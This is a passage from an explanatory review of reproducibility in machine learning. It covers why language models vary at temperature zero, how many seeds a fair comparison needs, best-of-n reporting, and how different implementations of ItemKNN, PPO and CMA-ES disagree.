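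The effects of changing software versions have been harder to establish. Rivera-Landos and colleagues built copies of PyTorch, another widely used machine-learning library, from just before and just after individual bug fixes. Keeping the seeds and data splits the same, they found no evidence that the fixes changed the trained models' performance, though their sample of bugs was small. This is weak evidence that average scores stay the same across versions, but two versions could still produce different networks.

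In experimental algorithmics, the set-up can change the result even when the program involves no machine learning. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley cite work on SAT solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula true. On the same hardware, differences in set-up changed the number of problems solved by 5 to 40%. Solvers usually run against a time limit, so anything that slows the computer can keep them from finishing a problem they would otherwise have solved.

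### Why language models change their answers at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature determines how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score. Because the model's weights also no longer change, the same question should always get the same answer.

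Setting a language model's temperature to zero often doesn't make its answers repeatable. Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were always the same. At the 103rd, 992 answers said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

The usual explanation was that parallel threads finish in a varying order, which changes the order in which numbers are added. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation, and Thinking Machines quotes it in order to reject it. Running a language model only to answer questions normally doesn't require additions in an arbitrary order. Horace He of Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time.

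Thinking Machines blames the batch size instead. A server processes many users' requests together to make better use of the GPU, and the size of this batch depends on how busy the server is. The numerical routines divide the work differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a routine that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d. If a request is alone, the routine splits the sum between two processors to keep both busy, giving (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers in each from left to right, giving ((a + b) + c) + d.

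In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1 from left to right gives 1. Adding the first two and the last two separately, then combining the results, gives 0. The correct answer is 2. Another user's request can therefore change the answer to yours if it changes how the sum is split, even though no information passes between the requests.

Thinking Machines seems to be right about the main cause, but its claim that the routines themselves are deterministic is too general. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a single prompt repeatedly on an NVIDIA H100, with no other requests in the batch, and still got different texts. The differences came from cuDNN's default routine for attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, and disappeared when the researchers switched that routine off.

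A rounding error changes the text only if two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Qi and colleagues' runs, the leading token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th position and another token overtook it, so the model continued a different text from then on. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such texts separate by sending 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then again under normal load. Typically hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but after it most pairs of texts had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

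### Rounding more finely

Near-ties flip more often when numbers are stored less precisely. Most language models now run in BF16, a 16-bit format with only eight binary digits of precision. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If each is added to the 1 separately, it is rounded away and the total stays at 1. In Qi and colleagues' example, the drop from 24.625 to 24.5 is a single BF16 step.

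Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. Accuracy varied most when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, solved the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, so the best and worst must have been at least 17 points apart. The standard deviation was 5.74 points in FP16, a 16-bit format with 11 binary digits, and zero in the 32-bit format.

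A test with 30 problems exaggerates the effect, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's score in BF16 was only 1.04 points. But over 90% of its answers still diverged at some point in the text when the set-up changed, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format. Models that didn't reason at length varied less, probably because shorter answers contain fewer near-ties.

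The 32-bit format doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge, since finer rounding makes differences rare but can't rule them out.

### What exact repetition costs

Getting exactly the same answer every time requires controlling the order of the additions. Thinking Machines rewrote the main routines to be batch-invariant, so they group the additions in the same way for every batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical. However, the routines can no longer use the fastest grouping for each batch.

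Other teams have tried to avoid that drawback. Gond and colleagues generate tokens in the usual fast way, then recheck them in blocks of fixed size. If a token differs, the server returns to that point and continues. More than half of the requests never need to go back. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad every batch with dummy requests up to one fixed size. Qi and colleagues process prompts together but fix the batch size and give each request a row of fixed width, so the other requests can't affect the grouping.

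| Repair | Measured by | Cost compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant routines | Thinking Machines | 1,000 short answers take 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| Batch-invariant routines | Gond and colleagues | Output falls from 931 to about 415 tokens per second |
| Batch-invariant routines | Zhao and colleagues | Output per second falls by up to 74% |
| Batch-invariant routines | Qi and colleagues | Answers take 118 to 150% longer |
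| Padding to a fixed batch size | Zhao and colleagues | One step takes 32.6 milliseconds instead of 19.4 |
| Padding to a fixed batch size | Qi and colleagues | Answers take more than three times as long |
| Rows of fixed width | Qi and colleagues | Answers take 5.4 to 6.9% longer on average |

Most of these teams were measuring a rival's method as well as their own, and the results depend heavily on the load. Qi and colleagues tested their own version of the padding method with four requests in a batch padded to 256, which is close to the worst case for padding. Their own method also slows down when prompts vary in length, and on one group of four realistic requests it took 43.5% longer than ordinary batching. In Gond and colleagues' test, only one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, but all 11 slowed down.

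Better programming may reduce the slowdown caused by deterministic routines. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its routines add only about 1.8% to the response time. But they work on one generation of NVIDIA GPUs with fixed software versions, and somebody would have to write and maintain such routines for every other kind of hardware.

### What deterministic settings guarantee

In 2020, Pham and colleagues described what deterministic training required. Besides fixing the seeds, a programmer had to load data with a single process, set TensorFlow to exclude cuDNN's nondeterministic routines, and run any remaining additions whose order could vary on one CPU thread. Running the whole program on one thread would be simpler, but many models would then take months or years to train.

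PyTorch and TensorFlow now have general switches that make certain operations avoid nondeterministic algorithms. Yuan and colleagues warn that results can still differ with the switches on. A deterministic algorithm gives the same output for the same input on the same system, so results can still differ if the batch size or the GPU changes.

vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, has a batch-invariant mode to deal with changing batches. According to its documentation page, vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the mode works on NVIDIA GPUs of compute capability 8.0 or higher (a version number for the chip's features) and on some AMD and Intel hardware. An earlier vLLM page required 9.0, so support has widened. It isn't flawless yet. The developer monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes an automatic test that generates the same text in two ways with the mode switched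 on. The two texts should always match, but on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs they sometimes don't.

Even when everything works, the guarantee of identical output covers only one set-up. Zhao and colleagues exclude from it any change in hardware, routine version, number format or the number of GPUs sharing a model, and Thinking Machines expects other GPUs or PyTorch versions to give different values. Authors who want others to reproduce their output exactly must therefore record their whole environment as well as the seed. A team without the same hardware can usually check only whether the scores and conclusions agree.

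## How many runs does a fair comparison need?

A result can repeat exactly and still be due to luck, because the random seed determines one of many possible training runs, and another seed would have given a different score.

In the hypothetical paper from the first section, method A beat method B by 0.5 percentage points. Suppose A really is 0.5 points better on average, and each method's scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the researchers train each method once, B will come out ahead 36% of the time. If that happens and they publish their seeds, everyone who reruns the code will find B ahead too. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) describes a scan of up to 10,000 seeds on a standard image-classification task. Its title is a joke about treating a lucky seed as an improvement.

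A standard deviation of 1 point is realistic. In the previous section, the sets of 16 fixed-seed runs whose best and worst scores differed by 1.6 to 2.9 points had standard deviations of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents try to improve a small language model, most standard deviations over three training seeds are between 1 and 3 points, and the largest is 6.9.

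Training seeds are only one source of variation. The score also depends on how the researchers split the examples into training and test sets. For a single trained network, a limited test set gives only an estimate of its accuracy on all the images it might be given. Researchers often report only the error from the limited test set. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a language-model project that had compared training recipes as if the same recipe would always give the same score. When the team later changed only the seed, the variation between trainings was about twice the error from the limited test set.

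### Detecting half a point

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when the methods are equally good. If both methods have standard deviation σ and the true difference is δ, the number of runs per method is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²,

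where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, this gives 2 × 7.85/0.25, or about 63 runs of each method.

| True difference | Runs per method, standard deviation 1 point | Runs per method, standard deviation 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 63 | 252 |
| 1 point | 16 | 63 |
| 2 points | 4 | 16 |

The smallest numbers are slightly optimistic, because the formula treats the standard deviation as known.

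A team that drew 20 new seeds for each method, as in the first section's example, would detect the half-point difference only about 35% of the time. With five runs of each, the measured gap would have to exceed 1.24 points to be significant, so any significant result in A's favour would make its advantage look at least two and a half times its true size.

Single runs are even less informative when scores vary widely. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), on training agents to operate software, considers a published gain of 7.7 points alongside the standard deviation of about 30 points in some of its own experiments. If both figures applied to the same comparison, a single run of each method would favour the wrong one 33 to 44% of the time. This doesn't show that the published gain was wrong, because the standard deviation comes from different experiments. An earlier draft of the paper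 concluded from 0 successes out of 14 that one kind of repair was impossible, but over five seeds that repair's success rate ranged from 0 to 86%.

Researchers also need the standard deviation to plan an experiment, and a few runs give only a rough estimate of it. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) uses six seeds to estimate how many runs would reveal differences in how well a speech model serves different groups of people. The estimates range from 1 to 94, and the paper warns that they are accurate only to an order of magnitude. If six runs give a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is about 0.6 to 2.5 points, so the 63 runs could be anything from 25 to 378.

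### Reporting the best of five runs

Researchers can make their method look better than an equally good one by running it several times and reporting only the best run. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the method's mean. If methods A and B are equally good and both have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five runs of A will score 1.16 points higher on average than a single run of B. A will win five times out of six, because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the best. The average advantage is 0.56 standard deviations for the best of two runs, 1.54 for the best of ten and 1.87 for the best of 20, so most of it comes from the first few extra runs.

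Researchers can reasonably train five networks and use the one that scores highest on the validation set. For a fair comparison, they should also give the baseline five tries and compare the two winners on a test set that played no part in the choice. Some researchers have not followed this practice. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known code collections included a search for the best random seed.

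Companies can do the same with whole models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a few of them tested many variants privately on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes, and published only the best. In its simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Yang and Chen (2026) write in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

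Similar variants give less of an advantage than independent runs because they tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Twenty-seven identical copies would amount to a single try. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants increase the lead needed to be convincing as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would.

### Thirty questions are too few

If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

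√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 50% on 30 questions, the standard error is √(0.25/30) = 0.091, or about 9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 68%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to every score. He treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the test is meant to represent.

Researchers often test language models on the 30 questions from one year of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on the 2024 AIME and two other tests. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure is probably a range, not a standard deviation, because the standard deviation for independent answers to 30 questions cannot exceed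 9.1 points. Still, recent methods' gains over a small DeepSeek model fell entirely within the variation of that model's own scores.

Asking each question many times removes only part of the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, caused by the model's varying answers, from data noise, caused by the limited set of questions. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), averaging 32 answers per question reduced the standard deviation between runs on the AIME to about 1 point. But every run used the same 30 questions, so the model's general mathematical ability remained much less certain. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, repeated answers can remove at most two thirds of the variance.

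Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this either. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, it leaves the variance with one answer per question unchanged, and asking each question again no longer reduces that variance.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. The 2,500 questions in the MGSM test are 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. When Miller treated the translations of a problem as a group, the standard error for one model rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

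Comparing two models image by image can reduce the standard error of the difference between their scores. In the hypothetical paper, both networks labelled the same 10,000 images, and A got 50 more right than B. If the scores had come from separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be 0.4 points, and a lead of 0.5 points would not be significant. When the images are the same, the standard error depends on how often the networks disagree. If they disagree on 400 images, with A right on 225 and B right on 175, the standard error of the lead is about √400 = 20 images, so a lead of 50 is significant. If they disagree on 1,000 images, the standard error is about 32 and the same lead is not significant. Even a significant lead only shows that this particular network beats the other one, and B might win if both were retrained with new seeds.

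### Ten identical runs that looked like two algorithms

The best-known warning about seeds came from reinforcement learning. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated animal run, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016. This shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often, because it is only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five.

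According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper on deep reinforcement learning that Henderson and colleagues (2017) reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and some averaged only their best runs. In one of Henderson and colleagues' own comparisons, one algorithm scored 44% higher than another, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 81% lower to 112% higher. They suggested power analysis rather than a fixed number of runs, and *How Many Random Seeds?* took up that approach the next year.

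### New seeds on the same split

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much each source of variation affects benchmark results. They used five tasks, from classifying images to predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they trained a network 200 times, varying only that source. Changing the data split had the largest effect. Changing the initial weights, which researchers vary most often, usually produced less than half as much variance. Repeating the automatic hyperparameter search had about as much effect as changing the initial weights.

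The effects of different sources of randomness do not simply add up. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the prediction error of a small language model had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. Independent effects would have combined to give 0.0105. Each figure comes from only five models, but the pattern fits the finding in the previous section that any small disturbance can produce most of the spread.

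Bouthillier and colleagues also explain why many seeds on one fixed split help less than one would expect. The runs share whatever is unusual about that split, so their scores are correlated. If the average correlation is ρ, the variance of the mean of k runs is

σ²/k + ρσ²(k − 1)/k,

which never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, even thousands of runs are worth only about two independent ones. This is close to what happened in practice. On the task where varying only the initial weights worked best, 100 such runs were worth about two runs in which everything varied.

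Varying everything means searching for new hyperparameters each time, which took 1,070 hours for 100 results. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend searching once and varying everything else, which took 21 hours and was the best of their faster options. They also recommend giving both methods the same splits and seeds and comparing them pair by pair. If paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, detecting the half-point difference takes 32 pairs instead of 63 runs of each method. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) also finds that using several splits reduces the variance of benchmark results.

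They recommend at least 29 runs per method. This is fewer than 63 because they are looking for a larger difference, where A beats B in at least 75% of paired runs, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.95 standard deviations. In their simulations, comparing single runs missed about 75% of improvements that large, while their test missed about 30%.

### Getting more out of a few runs

Even 29 runs can take too much computing time. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days of GPU time. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on a 26-game benchmark that needs less computation, then drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs and reported the median score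 across games, which took 50 to 100 runs to become reliable.

They recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. It varies less because it uses half of the scores, while the median depends on only one or two games in the middle. They also recommend publishing an interval with every summary score. A program computes it by repeatedly drawing runs at random from each game's results, allowing repeats, and recalculating the summary each time. The middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval. This works well with ten runs per game, but with three the intervals are too narrow.

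The case study also found a hidden form of best-of-n selection. Papers on the CURL algorithm had reported the highest score reached during training, while other papers reported the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues also used the highest score for DER, an older algorithm, it did far better than CURL.

Agarwal and colleagues reject fixed seeds because the chosen seeds may favour some algorithms and don't show what would happen with other seeds. They also advise against significance tests, which reduce the evidence to a yes or no. Bouthillier and colleagues, however, recommend a test. Intervals seem the better default for a published paper, because readers can judge whether the plausible gains are large enough to matter.

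### What researchers report now

Many papers still don't report uncertainty. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found a measure of spread in 32 of the 83 studies where one was relevant, and significance tests in 46 of 101. Only 28 of those 46 corrected for multiple tests. The median number of tests was 24, and 24 independent tests at the 5% level have a 71% chance of at least one false positive. In evolutionary computation, where repeated runs often take little compute, *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) found that 49% of 168 papers reported statistical tests, but only 14% reported a correction for multiple tests.

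Practice varies just as much for language models. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. In their review, 20 models had a stated number of runs on the AIME. Twelve of these had at least ten runs, and three had only one. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the one ranked just below it, and the test scores supported only three. Adjacent models in a ranking of hundreds are bound to have close scores, so this doesn't discredit larger gaps.

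When another AI model grades the answers, the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also add variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring this variation made standard errors 53 to 70% too small. Adding more questions doesn't help, because the same judge grades them all.

### Models that nobody can afford to train twice

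A large language model may cost too much to train even twice. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports that repeated seeds are uncommon in comparisons of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, and cites work that used one run per method on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Variation between training runs hardly matters to someone choosing between two finished models. The standard error of the test scores covers the remaining uncertainty, along with repeated answers where a model's output varies. Bouthillier and colleagues accordingly say their method doesn't apply to models the user cannot retrain. A researcher who claims that a new training method caused an improvement needs more than one run of each method, because single runs cannot separate the method's effect from the effect of the random seed.

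There are cheaper ways to estimate how large that luck might be:

- **Repeat the experiment on a small model.** *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) uses three seeds at its smallest scale only. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, but the new method's lead was large enough to be significant anyway. Applying the result to larger models assumes that they vary in the same way.
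- **Repeat the end of training.** In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three repeats of the last 10% with different data gave average scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, though single tasks varied by up to 0.9. The three runs shared the first 90%, so this probably understates the variation between complete trainings.
- **Compare the last saved versions of one run.** *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that their spread correlates closely with the spread from new initial weights (R² = 0.82) and from a new data order (R² = 0.86). This helps to identify noisy benchmarks, but a high correlation doesn't mean that the spreads are equally large.

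None of these methods can reveal how often a full-size training run would go badly wrong. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Most runs behaved very similarly, but a few were outliers. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, which uses three seeds for most of its comparisons, one of the three runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model failed to converge. A team that trained with only one of those seeds would have missed the risk or, if it had used the failing seed, might have rejected the method.

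## Why do two implementations of the same method disagree?

A paper describes a method in a few pages of text and formulas, so a programmer who turns it into code has to decide many things that the paper leaves open. Two programmers often decide differently, so a baseline's score can depend on which library the researchers took it from. Repeated runs of one program show how much luck affects its score, but not whether another team's program for the same method does the same thing.

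### One film recommender in two libraries

A recommender system suggests films, songs or products to people based on what they liked before. Item-based nearest neighbours, or ItemKNN, is a simple, common method. It treats two films as similar if the same people liked both. To score a film for someone, it adds up the film's similarities to films the person already likes, counting only the k nearest neighbours. It then recommends the films with the highest scores.

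In *Evaluating the performance-deviation of itemKNN in RecBole and LensKit*, Schmidt, Prinz and Nitschke (2024) ran itemKNN in these two free libraries. They used the same training and test data in both, set k to 20 and generated ten recommendations per person. The first test used ML-100K, a set of 100,000 film ratings, and a single random seed.

| Score | LensKit | RecBole |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 0.3067 | 0.3747 |
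| Precision@10 | 0.2749 | 0.3187 |
| Recall@10 | 0.3206 | 0.2086 |

Precision is the share of the ten recommended films that the person liked in the test data. Recall is the share of those liked films that appear among the ten. nDCG also takes account of the order, so a correct film in first place counts for more than one in tenth. RecBole's nDCG is 22% higher than LensKit's. (The paper gives 18%, which is how far LensKit falls short of RecBole.)

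The recall figures are odd because, for any one person, an extra correct recommendation raises both precision and recall. RecBole can have higher average precision but lower average recall only if it does better for people with many liked films and worse for people with few, or if the two libraries compute something differently.

Schmidt and colleagues first looked at the nDCG code. The formula is

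nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / IDCG@10, with DCG@10 = Σ (2^relᵢ − 1)/log₂(i + 1),

where i runs over the ten places in the list and relᵢ is 1 if the film in place i is correct and 0 if it isn't. IDCG is the DCG of the best possible list. The libraries disagree about what is possible. Suppose someone liked only five films in the test data. RecBole divides by the value for five correct films, which is 2.95. LensKit divides by the value for ten, which is 4.54, although nobody could find ten. A perfect list then scores 1 in RecBole and 0.65 in LensKit.

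Researchers changed LensKit's formula to match RecBole's, and the gap between their scores on ML-100K shrank from 18% to 5%. It isn't clear how much of this came from the formula, because the data had apparently changed between the two tests as well. The formula change can only raise LensKit's score, yet its published score fell from 0.3067 to 0.2540. RecBole's fell from 0.3747 to 0.2674, although nobody had altered RecBole. The later test kept only ratings above three stars, which left 55,375 of the 100,000, and treated them all alike.

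The second cause was an ambiguity in the method itself. A film's "k nearest neighbours" can mean the nearest among all films or the nearest among the films a person likes. RecBole finds each film's k nearest neighbours in the whole catalogue and sets its other similarities to zero. LensKit keeps every similarity and picks the k largest among the films the person likes.

The two readings can rank the same films in opposite orders. Suppose k = 2 and someone likes films B, C and D. Film X has a similarity of 0.9 to film A, 0.8 to B, 0.3 to C and 0.2 to D. LensKit adds the similarities to B and C, so X scores 1.1. RecBole uses A and B as X's neighbours, but the person likes only B, so X scores 0.8. Film Y has a similarity of 0.5 to both B and C and less to everything else, so it scores 1.0 in both libraries. LensKit therefore recommends X first, and RecBole recommends Y first.

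The evidence for this second cause is clearer. On ML-1M, a set of about a million ratings, LensKit scored 0.2261 with the corrected formula and RecBole scored 0.2586. A new method scoring 0.24 would have beaten ItemKNN in LensKit but not in RecBole. When Schmidt and colleagues made LensKit discard the same similarities as RecBole, it also scored 0.2586, and the two libraries nearly matched on all four datasets and all three seeds.

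Adopting RecBole's interpretation of the method raised LensKit's score on three datasets but lowered it from 0.0978 to 0.0935 on ModCloth, a clothing dataset. The gap in recall remains unexplained because the team reported only nDCG after the first test.

### Libraries that mark their own work

Most recommender libraries also contain their own scoring code, so comparing their published scores can mix up two differences. Bellogín and Said (2021), in *Improving Accountability in Recommender Systems Research Through Reproducibility*, separated them. They ran two methods in LensKit and in another library, RankSys. They scored the results first with each library's own code and then with RiVal, an independent toolkit that treats both libraries alike. These are the nDCG scores on Yelp2013, a set of reviews:

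| Scoring | LensKit, matrix factorisation | RankSys, matrix factorisation | LensKit, user-based neighbours | RankSys, user-based neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each library's own code | 0.986 | 0.009 | 0.075 | 0.008 |
| RiVal, ranking only the person's test items | 0.896 | 0.882 | 0.825 | 0.709 |
| RiVal, ranking the items in the training data | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.036 |

When each library scores its own matrix factorisation, LensKit's score is about 110 times RankSys's. When the same code scores both, the result depends on which items the recommenders have to rank. LensKit scores higher if they rank only the items that the person went on to rate, and RankSys scores higher if they have to find those items among everything else. Bellogín and Said regard the first task as unrealistic, because a real service doesn't know in advance what someone will rate. The 110-fold gap therefore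 mostly reflects different tasks, but the remaining differences come from the recommenders.

RankSys produced no score on a third dataset, Lastfm. Its code computes the value of a correct item as a power of 2, with the person's rating as the exponent. That works for ratings from one to five, but Lastfm records how often people listened to each item. One exponent was 99,865, which gives a number with about 30,000 digits.

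### What the PPO paper left out

The best-documented case of a method whose success depends on details outside its published description is PPO (proximal policy optimization), one of the most popular algorithms in reinforcement learning. Introduced in 2017, it adjusts a policy, the rule by which a program chooses its actions. Large adjustments are risky because the data came from the old policy and may not be a good guide to how a very different one will perform. PPO's predecessor, TRPO, limits each adjustment with a calculation that requires a lot of computing. PPO instead uses clipping, which requires less. It compares an action's new probability with its old one, and once the ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further out no longer improves the score that PPO is maximizing.

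Researchers widely credited clipping for PPO's lead over TRPO. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, looked at PPO's standard code and found nine other features that the paper barely described or didn't mention. The code rescales the rewards, for example, and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training. None of these features is specific to PPO, so the team could remove them from PPO and add them to TRPO. They trained at least 80 programs for each figure below, on three simulated walking and hopping tasks:

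| Task | TRPO | TRPO with the extra features | PPO without them | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

Engstrom and colleagues found that the usual implementation of PPO scores 501 points higher than TRPO on Walker2d, but 56 points lower without its extra features. On Humanoid, TRPO with those features outscores the full version of PPO. PPO without clipping scored 831 on Humanoid, slightly more than the standard version.

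The paper goes too far in saying that the choice of algorithm doesn't seem to have a significant effect once the features are the same. On Walker2d and Humanoid, the 95% confidence intervals for full PPO and the improved TRPO don't overlap. The comparison also favours the improved TRPO, because the team searched for its best combination of features but used the standard code's features for PPO. Still, the table does show that the extra features explain most of PPO's published advantage over TRPO.

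Engstrom and colleagues fully tested only four of the nine features, and PPO has many more than nine. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists 13 that apply to every task and 24 for particular kinds of task or network. One is the value of epsilon, a small constant in Adam, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. PPO's official code sets it to 0.00001, while the default is 0.00000001 in PyTorch and 0.0000001 in TensorFlow. The PPO paper doesn't mention the constant, and the official program has no option for changing it. Anyone who implements PPO from the paper will probably use a different value without knowing it.

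The official code also changed over time. On the Atari game Breakout, the original paper reported a score of 274.8. The documentation of a revised version gave 114.26 in 2018, and the January 2020 version scored about 409 in the post's tests. "The official implementation" therefore doesn't identify a program without a version. The post's authors chose the 2020 version and copied it faithfully, including its handling of games cut short by a time limit, which they thought was wrong.

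The problem also occurs in language models. Developers have used PPO to train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, and *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024) describes further implementation details that others often overlook in this training.

### Are the public versions of PPO interchangeable?

Few researchers write PPO themselves, so they need to know whether their choice of library matters. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found 23 papers that assumed it doesn't. The team then trained five public versions of PPO on 56 Atari games, five times per game, with the same hyperparameters, and called a run superhuman if it beat a professional human tester's score.

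Half of the runs with Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines (the official code) were superhuman, compared with fewer than 15% of those with RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers traced its poor results to a misleading code example in their repository. The library can do much better, as the ICLR Blog Track post lists a published Breakout score of about 400 for it, level with the leading libraries. The test therefore shows what a careful user gets by following the examples, which is what matters for a baseline, but it is weaker evidence of the quality of the underlying code. Nobody has explained RLlib's results.

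The three better versions were about equally good overall but differed significantly in nine games. Hundal and colleagues looked for reasons in the code and tested three:

- **Length of a game.** Baselines let a game run beyond 108,000 frames, and the other two stopped it there. With the same limit, Baselines' average score on Atlantis fell from 2,088,141 to 848,218, close to the others. The differences were no longer significant in three of the nine games.
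- **Limiting large weight updates.** The versions used different library functions for this. Switching the step off everywhere left the discrepancies in place.
- **Averaging over processes.** Only Baselines averaged its updates over several processes. Switching this off didn't help either.

The implementations still differed on six games. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL later found two more inconsistencies that might explain these differences. Chance may explain some too, because 56 tests at the 5% level should produce about three false positives. Only four of the nine original differences would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, the strictest common adjustment for multiple tests. One of those four, Chopper Command, is hard to dismiss because the other two versions averaged over 5,500 points while Baselines averaged 841, and the new time limit barely changed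 that gap.

The team also checked whether switching libraries could change a paper's conclusions. The 2017 study of continuous-control tasks that criticised searches for the best seed had also recommended settings for another algorithm, DDPG. When the team tested these with Stable Baselines3's version of DDPG, one recommendation held and two didn't. A larger network no longer beat a smaller one, and leaving the rewards unscaled was no longer best. Hundal and colleagues say that the outcomes "flipped", but the recommended settings lost their lead without becoming worse than the alternatives. With five runs per setting, the test could easily have missed a real advantage.

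They recommend that libraries routinely compare their versions with one another, which Tianshou's developers said they already planned to do.

### Five official versions of one optimiser

*On Equivalence of Algorithm's Implementations* (Biedrzycki, 2019) compares five versions of the optimisation algorithm CMA-ES, all from the website of one of its inventors, so outsiders misreading a paper can't explain the differences between them. CMA-ES tries a cloud of random points, then moves and reshapes the cloud according to which points do best. Four of the versions were in C, Java, Matlab and Python, and the fifth was a simplified Python program. Biedrzycki ran them all on COCO's 24 standard functions with five variables each, so the test problems and scoring were identical.

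The implementations all gave different results. They needed about the same number of evaluations on the first function, a simple bowl. But on the fifth, a plain slope whose lowest point is in a corner of the permitted region, the slowest implementation needed 13 times as many as the fastest. The Java version was best on six functions and the C version on one.

Boundary handling caused much of this. An optimiser that chooses at random will sometimes propose a value that isn't allowed, such as 1.2 when the maximum is 1. A program can:

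- clamp the value to the limit, giving 1;
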